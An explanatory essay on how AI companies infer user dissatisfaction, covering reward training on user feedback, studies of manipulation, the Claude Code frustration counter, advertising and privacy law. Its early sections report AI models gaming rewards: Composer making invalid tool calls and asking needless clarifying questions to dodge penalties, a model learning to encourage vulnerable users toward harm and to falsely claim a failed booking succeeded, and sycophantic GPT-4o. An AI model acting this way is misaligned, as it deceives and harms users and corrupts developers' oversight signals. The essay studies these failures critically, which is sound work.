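Composer also learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It uses tool calls to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid one, so those failures didn't count against the model. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

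Later, the model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions would have been useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking more. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they hadn't changed the reward. This is a problem for the view that an assistant should ask when in doubt, because a model can learn to ask questions to avoid penalties.

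Jackson and colleagues reply that gaming is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher. People trying to get something done are less forgiving, so each trick "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

That is true, but the dispute is about whether the reward captures what users want. Their own examples also give the reply little support. Cursor found the needless questions through its monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't say that users exposed the broken calls. Those calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding that evidence.

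### Tricks that users wouldn't notice

Cursor's reply works best for failures that show up quickly. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, users will probably complain about a program that crashes, but probably not about one that runs well today and stores passwords carelessly. If careless code is also quicker to write and easier to accept, the reward could favour it. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will soon work for hours between messages and that users will then judge a finished result. This should make the feedback clearer, but it will still miss any fault that users can't see in the result.

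Kongsilp (2026) tested this difference directly in *Learning through Discernment*. Very small language models worked through simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. One kind of judge was a separate model that was given only the user's request and reaction. In a shopping task, the simulated users knew what the model had bought for them. An early version of the judge counted polite resignation as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. With a later version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, four of five runs stayed close to models that learned from the true outcomes, but only for about two weeks.

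In a customer-service task, the customers saw the conversation but not the company's records, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The models didn't need to deceive anyone to get this result, because the thanks were sincere. If the tenant's assistant emailed her letter to an address that no longer worked and told her it was sent, she would thank it too, and training on her thanks would reward the mistake.

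Kongsilp's models are far smaller than any leading assistant, and no real people took part. But a more capable model would have the same problem, because a user's reaction can't contain information the user never had.

Some users notice when an assistant is trying to please them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some who felt manipulated by flattery stopped chatting with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks. This partly supports Cursor's reply, but it also suggests how the signal could fail. If people who dislike flattery stop chatting, the company hears mostly from those who like it, and its figures improve.

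### Targeting the users it works on

The best-known experiment on manipulation itself is early and small. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Meta model on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been through safety training.

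In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while treating everyone else properly.

Such a small share is enough because a model can learn to treat those users differently. Suppose that encouragement gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one point with anyone else. A model that can't tell them apart would lose an average of 0.96 points per user by encouraging everybody, so it would score better by encouraging nobody. A model that can recognize the vulnerable 2% from what they write would gain an average of 0.02 points per user by encouraging only them. A smaller group would give the model fewer examples to learn from, but targeting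 that group would still score best. An assistant can therefore use the same cues to adapt to a person or to exploit her.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This made little difference to the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.
- They had another model remove conversations it considered harmful. This helped in some settings and backfired in another, where a chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking tool failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. With it, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to put people off travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

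Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the harm, particularly when few users were vulnerable. The model's written reasoning was not a safeguard either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The simulation made some of this manipulation easier to produce. Its descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible, although Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that hint. They also admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful advice, which is plausible, but it doesn't show how strongly a commercial model trained on many other rewards would respond to those users.

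*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well they work, since a model could use them often without success. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives shifted people's beliefs, at least briefly, in everyday conversations about advice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how manipulation might build up as agreeable replies bring someone back to talk about a conflict, she confides more, and the assistant then uses her worries to steer her. It adds that the studies it cites haven't established the full loop.

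### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has run a comparable experiment on a live product. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then rewarded the chatbot for replies the model rated likely to get one, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

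| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight answered a string of gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

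The 28% increase amounts to fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 replies, which seems too small a gain to justify a 16% drop in helpfulness. However, the helpfulness score came from a model trained on paid raters' judgements, and users may value warmth more than the raters did. Hearts are also explicit praise, so the experiment didn't directly test rewarding the absence of complaints. It does show that gaming occurs outside simulations. A needless goodbye hardly counts as manipulation, though, because it is more likely to puzzle people than to change their minds.

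### GPT-4o's flattery

Users' ratings also contributed to a more serious failure at OpenAI. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

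OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

OpenAI also relied on users' reactions when it decided to release the update. A small group had tried it and seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later said this was "the wrong call".

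Later events give Cursor's reply some support. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback had helped it see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update. But the earlier trial with real users had missed the problem, and this flattery was hard to overlook, so a milder version might have stayed in place.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. However, Carroll and colleagues warn that optimizing over a longer period gives a system more opportunity to manipulate people, because it can change them gradually over many conversations. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but the training was too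 unstable to settle the question.

### When users say goodbye

An app that earns money from the time people spend on it earns less when they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens at that moment in apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support.

Researchers had a language model hold short conversations with six popular companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it, so the practice isn't inevitable.

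The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion app for 15 minutes and said goodbye when told to. They could then stay or leave. In a separate experiment, other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Extra seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
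| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Curiosity kept people talking after the hint, and anger prompted many of the messages after the other replies. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% answered politely, even to replies they disliked.

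The hint was the most effective tactic and provoked the least resistance, with no significant effect on people's intention to quit or to warn others. Cursor's reply therefore fails here. A company that counted complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove the hint, and one that rewarded longer conversations would have an incentive to use it.

De Freitas and colleagues don't establish why the apps behave this way. Optimization could have taught the models to do it, or developers could have instructed them to, so the study is weak evidence about what training on dissatisfaction produces. It is good evidence that the tactics work. The experiment understates how much people may want to leave, since participants said goodbye on request and had been paid for their time.

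### What dissatisfaction can teach

Training on dissatisfaction can also improve a model. For *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had judged the user dissatisfied. They treated the disappointing reply as a bad example, showed the model the user's complaint, and had it write a new reply as the good example. Training then made replies like the new one more likely.

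Their smaller model's score on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval2, which compares models' answers, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Corrected for answer length, the win rate rose only 3 points, from 39.7% to 42.7%. More than 2 of those 3 points came from a warm-up on only 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user had later become satisfied. The method therefore seems to help, but by less than the headline figures. Nobody asked users whether they preferred the new model.

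Liu and colleagues got mixed results from similar data. They had GPT-4o-mini use negative feedback from users to rewrite the replies that had drawn it, then trained two smaller models on the rewrites. Training on rewrites from WildChat raised one model's score on a set of short questions from 6.09 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 23.4. Training it instead on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests raised its WildBench score to 28.7. The other model improved on both tests with the rewrites, but it too scored higher on WildBench when trained on the answers to random requests.

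They suggest that WildBench contains more precise instructions, and that a model that learns to infer unspoken wishes may follow stated ones less closely. If that's right, training on inferred dissatisfaction can make a model worse at following instructions even if it doesn't lead to manipulation. For example, a model that has learned that people usually want shorter letters might shorten a tenant's letter even though the tenant clearly asked for four paragraphs.

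Both studies used stored conversations with older models, so the model in training never interacted with those users and couldn't learn what would make them stop complaining. This removes the feedback loop through which Composer learned its tricks. It doesn't remove every bias, because some of the disappointing replies may have been correct but unwelcome.

Another approach learns from what the user says next and doesn't reduce it to a score. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues compare how likely the model is to write each word with and without knowledge of the user's next message:

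signal for a word = log (probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose the tenant next asks for plainer language, and her request lowers the probability of a stock phrase from 30% to 3%. The signal is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 0.1, which is about −2.3, so training makes the phrase rarer. If she writes about something else, the probabilities barely change, so training barely changes the model.

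Training on about 14,000 conversations brought mostly modest gains. One model's win rate on AlpacaEval2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model improved more on that benchmark but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The method doesn't reward silence, so a model gains nothing by making people stop replying, but it also learns nothing from people who leave without replying. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that learning from follow-up messages may reward evasive or misleading answers, as could happen if people keep asking for reassurance.

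### Measuring without rewarding

One response to these cases is that a company may measure inferred dissatisfaction as a check but should never use it as a reward. It could instead reward its model for things such as writing code that works or including the facts the tenant gave in the letter. A model that isn't rewarded for lowering measured dissatisfaction is less likely to distort the measure, so a fall would be more likely to mean that people were better served.

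An obvious objection is that any figure a company watches becomes a target, and a measure becomes less reliable once people start to optimize it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can happen without reinforcement learning, because engineers who repeatedly retrain and adjust a system will keep the changes that improve the company's numbers. OpenAI did something like this when it released the GPT-4o update because users had reacted well to it. Han and colleagues recommend a similar practice. Because their predicted hearts closely matched the hearts that ten earlier models had received, they propose blocking any release that would lower the prediction, though only together with other checks.

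Suppose a company tests ten candidate models and releases the one with the least recorded dissatisfaction. If the candidates differ as much in how well they hide dissatisfaction as in how well they prevent it, on average about half of the winner's apparent advantage will come from hiding it. The company will then have selected for hiding dissatisfaction without rewarding any model for doing so.

The objection is sound, but choosing among ten candidates optimizes a measure much less strongly than training does. Han and colleagues' training ran for around 10,000 steps, and each could push the model a little further towards whatever earned hearts. The companion apps also show that a company can encourage manipulation by tracking the wrong metric, even without training a model on it.

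A company could further reduce the pressure toward manipulation by using signs of dissatisfaction to find faults and a separate measure to judge the repairs. If many people reword their requests for letters to landlords, an engineer can read a sample and discover that the drafts leave out dates. She can then test the next version by counting how many letters include the date. The model can't raise that count by making tenants feel better about a missing date.

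## Who may use the inference, and for what

A company that keeps inferred dissatisfaction out of a model's reward can still use it elsewhere. An engineer could use the estimate to find a fault, but a salesperson could also use it to time an offer, or a manager to see which employee is having a bad week. Companies rarely publish their detectors, so outsiders seldom learn where the results go, though an accident at Anthropic in March 2026 gave them an unusually close look.

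### The swear counter in Claude Code

On 31 March Anthropic mistakenly published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent. Developers who read the code found that it checks every user message for phrases such as "wtf", "awful", "so frustrating" and "this sucks", using a regular expression (a fixed pattern that software compares with text).

Rakutko reports in *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions* that when a message matches the pattern, Claude Code sends Anthropic a true-or-false value marking the message as negative. This record doesn't include the user's words, but Anthropic receives those anyway because its model has to read the message to answer it. A second pattern matches "continue" and "keep going", which may mean that the model stops too early.

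The check is crude. It would flag the tenant for writing that her flat is awful without heating, but miss her "ok thank you". A commenter on Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026) pointed out that it would also count "wtf! It is working!" as negative. Someone who types "this sucks" has voiced their dissatisfaction, so users were mainly surprised that Anthropic was counting such messages.

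Claude Code's frustration flag is used for measuring, in the sense given earlier, as Alex Kim and Boris Cherny describe it. Kim, an independent developer who published an early analysis, *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), spoke to Scientific American for *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. He said the flag doesn't change the model's replies and is "just a product health metric", which shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Cherny, who created Claude Code, publicly gave much the same explanation. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that he said the signal helps his team judge whether people are having a good experience, and that they plot it on a dashboard.

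The code only partly supports that account, because it runs on the user's computer and can't show what Anthropic's servers do with the flag. How long Anthropic keeps it, who can see it and whether anyone links it to a customer's account can't be learned from the code. Rakutko did find that events carry an identifier derived from the project's address, which would let Anthropic link all the sessions on one project. The leak also left out Claude's web and desktop apps, as PCWorld noted in *Claude Code is scanning your messages for curse words* (2026), so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they have a similar check.

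Accounts differ on whether frustration also triggered something users could see. Agnost AI's *We Dug Into Claude Code's Source Code* describes a banner that offers to file a bug report when someone writes a phrase such as "that's not right", and doesn't limit the banner to any group. But Rahat Chowdhury, a developer whom Tangermann quotes, found that only Anthropic's employees saw a prompt asking frustrated users to share their transcript. Rakutko also found this, and that the version for outside users disables the code. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, also read the bug-report prompt as an internal tool. The employees-only reading is more likely, because Agnost AI sells this kind of monitoring and had a reason to make the system sound impressive. Anthropic apparently counted other users' outbursts without asking them what was wrong.

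According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sometimes surveys ordinary users about how the session is going and may then ask to see the transcript. It uploads the transcript only if the user selects "Yes", and Anthropic keeps it for up to six months and can't train models on it. Users can also run a command, /insights, that labels their own sessions from frustrated to delighted. Rakutko reports that Claude Code saves those labels on the user's computer and doesn't send them anywhere. Few people could object to that use, since users are reading inferences about themselves.

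### How a signal changes its purpose

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American that even with a very simple detector, "how you use that information is a separate governance question". A company can collect a signal for one purpose and use it in other parts of a product, where users neither expect it nor agreed to it. For example, a company that has flagged the tenant as frustrated with her letter could use that flag elsewhere in its product.

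| Who uses the flag | What they do with it | What it means for her |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer | Finds that drafts often leave out dates | Better letters |
| The sales team | Offers her a paid plan right after a bad draft | She pays to escape a fault the company could have fixed |
| An advertiser | Shows her a heater while she is cold and annoyed | She may buy in haste |
| Her employer | Notes that she was irritable on Tuesday | Her standing at work may suffer |

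The flag is also less reliable for individuals than for totals. At the 61% precision in the earlier example, about four in ten flagged people would be content. An engineer can allow for that error rate in a chart of totals, but each wrong flag in a customer's record is a false statement about that customer.

Even just counting frustrated users can work against them. Another Slashdot commenter said that other industries use frustration indexes to check whether they are serving customers too well, since a company with hardly any unhappy customers may be spending more than it needs to. Nothing suggests that Anthropic does this, but the same dashboard could be used that way.

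A company could make drift much harder by keeping less data. To compare two releases, it needs only the number of messages and the number of flags for each. If it discards the link between flags and people, there is little left to misuse. But it could then no longer read the sessions that went wrong, which is often how engineers find the fault, so it might keep the link for a few weeks before deleting it.

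### Facebook and insecure teenagers

The best-known harmful example is a pitch to an advertiser, leaked from Facebook's Australian office and reported by *The Australian* on 1 May 2017. According to the document, Facebook could monitor posts and photos to work out when young people, some only 14, felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or like "a failure", and could identify moments when they needed a confidence boost.

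Facebook called the report misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. The company said the data were anonymous and aggregated, but that the research hadn't gone through its usual review.

If all of that is true, no teenager saw an ad because she felt worthless. But the analysis still went from research to an advertiser without the review that should have stopped it, as Facebook conceded in its reply. In her memoir *Careless People* and in testimony to the US Senate, both in 2025, former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams alleged that the company did share such information with advertisers. She gave the example of beauty ads for girls who had just deleted a selfie. Meta, as the company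 is now called, rejects her account. The public evidence shows that Facebook advertised the capability, but its use remains in dispute.

### What AI companies say about advertising

AI companies now face the same temptation. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October it offered them in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the Free and Go plans.

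OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system selects ads using the context and intent of the current conversation. If a user has personalization on, it can also use past chats, memory and "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience". Advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, and can't influence ChatGPT's answers. "Select signals" could include an estimate of dissatisfaction, though nothing indicates that OpenAI uses one.

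Under its *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, OpenAI doesn't place ads in conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, relationship distress, housing instability or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. It also avoids conversations in which profanity is central, mainly for the advertisers' sake. These rules are sensible, and they reverse the Facebook pitch by treating vulnerability as a reason not to show someone ads. But software has to detect loneliness before it can withhold an ad from a lonely person, so the safeguard depends on the same inference that a less scrupulous company would sell.

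The rules differ in Europe. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy separates personalized ads, which can use earlier chats and require consent, from generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and device type. For generic ads, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. When these ads arrived in August, OpenAI picked them from the topic of the current conversation, not from past chats or memories, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. This limits how much a user's history can influence an ad, but it has less effect on inferences about mood, because a single angry message can be enough to make one.

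Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its Meta AI chatbot to help choose the ads and recommendations in people's feeds, as Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune. It excludes certain sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). But excluding these topics doesn't obviously stop Meta from using a person's mood, since a tenant can be frustrated while discussing a boiler, which isn't a sensitive topic.

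Google says that Gemini chats "are not being used to show you ads", a statement that BGR's *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More* quotes with some scepticism. Anthropic promises in *Claude is a space to think* to keep Claude free of ads. Keeping an assistant free of ads removes one reason to exploit a user's frustration, but the company can still use that frustration to sell subscriptions.

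The companies made all of these promises themselves and could revise them. Axios observes that few rules directly govern chatbots that use information about a person to persuade that person. Bogen told Axios that without strong privacy protections, the incentive to make money from such information "will be hard to resist".

### Is an inference personal data?

European data protection law sets the strongest existing limit on using the inference. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's highest court held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, and that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. A note in the tenant's account that she is probably dissatisfied would almost certainly qualify, even if it's wrong.

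In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change to the definition of personal data that would mainly help organizations that can't identify the person behind the data. It probably wouldn't help a company that holds the tenant's account much, because that company can identify the tenant.

If the note is personal data, the company needs a legal ground for creating it and must tell her the purpose. She can ask for a copy and can object to any use of it for direct marketing. The company also can't reuse it for an incompatible purpose without her consent or specific legal authority. Under the GDPR, producing statistics generally counts as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards. The result should be aggregate and should not be used for decisions about a particular person. This distinction roughly separates Anthropic's dashboard from the uses Bogen worries about.

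Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who work on law and technology at Oxford, argue that the rights are weaker than they sound. In "A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (2019), they called inferences "economy class" personal data. Correcting an opinion is much harder than correcting a wrong address. If the company has recorded a 61% chance that the tenant is dissatisfied, her saying that she was content doesn't prove the estimate was badly made.

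Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify three things:

1. why these data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

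The person could later challenge an unreasonable inference, though EU law has no such general right. A count of frustrated messages probably wouldn't be risky enough for the right to apply, but a record that went to the tenant's employer might be. The second condition matters most here because it makes a company justify each new purpose separately, so a detector that was acceptable on a dashboard could fail as a tool for managing staff. Most of today's detectors would have difficulty meeting the third condition.

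California's main privacy law treats inferences more explicitly. It counts as personal information any inference that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. A flag that only adds to a total may fall outside this definition, because it isn't used to create a profile. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see inferences that meet the definition, including those it generated internally. The business needn't reveal trade secrets, such as the algorithm. The US has no comparable federal law, and Stanford University (2025) describes a patchwork of state rules.

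### Why the AI Act leaves out text

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, and its preamble lists satisfaction among the emotions covered. But the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes data from a face or voice, but not the words someone chooses to type.

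The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, which has applied since 2 February 2025, doesn't mention biometric data, so some readers thought it might cover text. Under the Commission's guidelines of that month, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes the way a person types, such as her rhythm on the keyboard, but not the text she writes. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the courts can settle the point.

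| How the system infers frustration | How the AI Act treats it |
|---|---|
| From the words the tenant types | Outside the rules on emotion recognition |
| From her voice, when she calls as a customer | Permitted, but high-risk, with a duty to inform her |
| From her voice or typing rhythm, when she is at work | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |

Under the original timetable, the duties in the middle row were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. The delay would not affect detectors that analyze only text.

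This distinction is hard to defend for assistants. Someone who types to ChatGPT in the morning and talks to it in the afternoon may reveal the same irritation both times, but only the inference from their voice falls under the rules. Lawmakers had some reason to draw the line there, since people can choose their words more easily than they can control their faces, and a broader definition would have covered every company that sorts its customer reviews. But it leaves a gap in the workplace. Rakutko notes that a business can switch on logging of the full prompts its staff send to Claude Code. If the business then ran a mood detector on those prompts, the GDPR would still apply, but under the Commission's reading the ban would not.

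Two other EU rules limit how the inference may be used, regardless of its source. The AI Act prohibits systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities such as age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, which would rule out the kind of targeting that Facebook denied doing.

### What people say they accept

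Surveys suggest that people care a lot about whether an inference is linked to them. In 2015, the media scholar Andrew McStay commissioned a survey of 2,068 people in the UK. About half rejected emotion detection in any form, just under a third accepted it if it didn't identify them, and only about 8% accepted it if it did. The survey predates today's assistants and covered uses such as advertising and games, so the figures may have changed, but the gap between the last two groups was large enough that it probably hasn't closed.

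People are also wary of emotion inference at work. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults about employers using AI to infer emotions. About half (51%) raised concerns about privacy, 36% feared that employers would accept wrong inferences at face value, 33% worried about unfair decisions, and 32% saw no benefit to themselves. The question was open-ended, so the share who would have agreed with each worry if asked directly is probably higher.

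Smaller studies help explain the unease. Roemmich and Andalibi (2021) interviewed 13 American social media users about systems that would detect their emotions and offer support. Their views were mostly negative, partly because they compared the software with the people who normally give such help. When Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers, some expected to manage their expressions to get acceptable readings from the software, much as some people already adjust their behaviour to influence what a feed shows them.

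Most of this research concerns employers and social media, where people can lose a job or an audience because of an inference. They may mind less when a company counts complaints about its own product. Reactions to the Claude Code leak were mixed. One developer on Hacker News said he would love an Anthropic engineer to look at whatever had made him write "WTF". Another said he was leaving because he suspected that swearing had made Claude's answers worse. The published code doesn't support that suspicion, but Anthropic hadn't explained to him what the flag was for.

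### Consent to an inference nobody mentioned

Companies often answer worries about how their inferences may be used by pointing to their terms, but few people could learn much from these. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), which compared six American developers, found that all six train models on chats by default. OpenAI relied on at least six separate policies, and the researchers had to read 28 documents in all.

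The controls can also have effects that users wouldn't guess. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that with at least two providers, a single click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the whole conversation be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Rakutko reports that opting out of training in Claude Code doesn't stop the tracking, which has to be turned off with a separate setting. Anthropic's documentation discloses that tracking as logging of "latency, reliability, and usage patterns". A careful reader might take "usage patterns" to mean which features people use, and would be unlikely to think of swearing.

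Clearer consent wording would fix part of the problem. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and a company can meet that standard for an inference it already plans to make. It can tell users that it estimates whether they are frustrated and uses the result to compare releases. Users can understand that without foreseeing each time they will be flagged as frustrated.

A user who asks a chatbot about her boiler can't give informed consent to inferences that the company hasn't thought of. Anthropic keeps consumers' data for five years if they allow training on it, and for 30 days if they don't. A model released in 2030 may be able to infer things from her messages that no one can infer today, so no one could have told her about those inferences in 2026. Medical researchers face a similar problem with stored blood samples, and some ask donors for broad consent to future studies.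 But an ethics committee normally reviews each of those studies, while a chatbot's terms of service don't provide for such a review.

A company might claim a legitimate interest instead of relying on consent. The GDPR then requires it to weigh that interest against the user's, taking into account what she could reasonably expect. A count of frustrated messages could pass that test if the company had disclosed it. Breaking the count down by customer, so that a sales team can see who is about to lose patience, would serve a new purpose, and the company should have to ask her about that purpose when it arises.

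## How the inference could be audited

Most users have no way to check whether an assistant has judged them dissatisfied. Outsiders only know that Claude Code flags frustrated messages because Anthropic published the code by mistake. An audit can't depend on such accidents. It has to establish whether the system infers dissatisfaction, whether the inference is right, what it changes, and where it is sent.

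A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A very accurate detector could still send its flags to the sales team, and an inaccurate one may do little harm if the company only uses its flags to plot a monthly total.

| | User | Outside researcher | Regulator | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system infer dissatisfaction? | Requests a copy of her data | Collects copies that users donate, or examines a model's internals | Demands documents | Lists its detectors |
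| Is the inference right? | Checks any entries she can see | Asks users about their entries | Demands test results | Asks the users it flagged |
| What does it change? | Compares replies with personalization on and off | Runs paired test accounts | Demands the results of experiments | Switches it off for a random group |
| Where does it go? | Asks who has received her data | Can seldom find out | Inspects records | Traces flags through its own systems |

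A company can answer all of these questions about its own product, but it has little reason to publish unfavorable answers. Outsiders are more independent but see much less, so most published methods are designed to work around a lack of access.

### What users' own data can show

Users who request a copy of their data under the GDPR can give it to researchers. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such donations to audit ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a person for later chats.

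The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, through a site that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The copies of their data from OpenAI contained the conversations, any ratings the user had given, and a record of each time ChatGPT wrote to its memory, so the researchers could trace every entry to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

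| What the researchers found | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| The user had asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something | 4% |
| Personal data, such as a name | 28% |
| Specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% |
| Psychological content, such as wishes, plans or emotions | 52% |

ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries without a detected request. The researchers detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". The phrases they list are all English, while 30 of the 65 participants wrote mainly in other languages, so they may have missed some requests. Most entries would still be unrequested unless they missed a great many. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details unasked, but says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive ones unless asked. However, 35% of participants had health information in their memories.

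Of the entries with psychological content, 73% recorded a wish or goal and only 14% recorded an emotion. The emotion entries number about 150, or 7% of all entries. OpenAI's policy is to favour lasting details over passing ones, so memory should leave out details such as the tenant's irritation with a letter. It could still store a lasting conclusion, such as "prefers short letters".

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's history. That history includes earlier memories, so some entries partly match other entries. The figure is 47% when each entry is compared only with the message that prompted it. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the entries by meaning, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical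 inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though a few of those may have come from uploaded files that it couldn't see. One person who asked for bands like Nirvana got the entry "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but isn't what they said.

Nobody asked the donors whether their entries were correct. That matters little for a name but would matter a great deal for dissatisfaction. The tenant's "ok thank you" would support a note that she was happy with her letter, but the note might still be wrong.

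The method also can't reveal an inference that the system never writes to memory. ChatGPT could score a message, use the score to choose a model for the next reply, and leave no trace in the file that the user downloads. The score could also be used as a training reward or plotted on a dashboard without appearing in that file. If the tenant finds nothing about her mood in her data, she has learned little more than that the system's memory contains no note about it.

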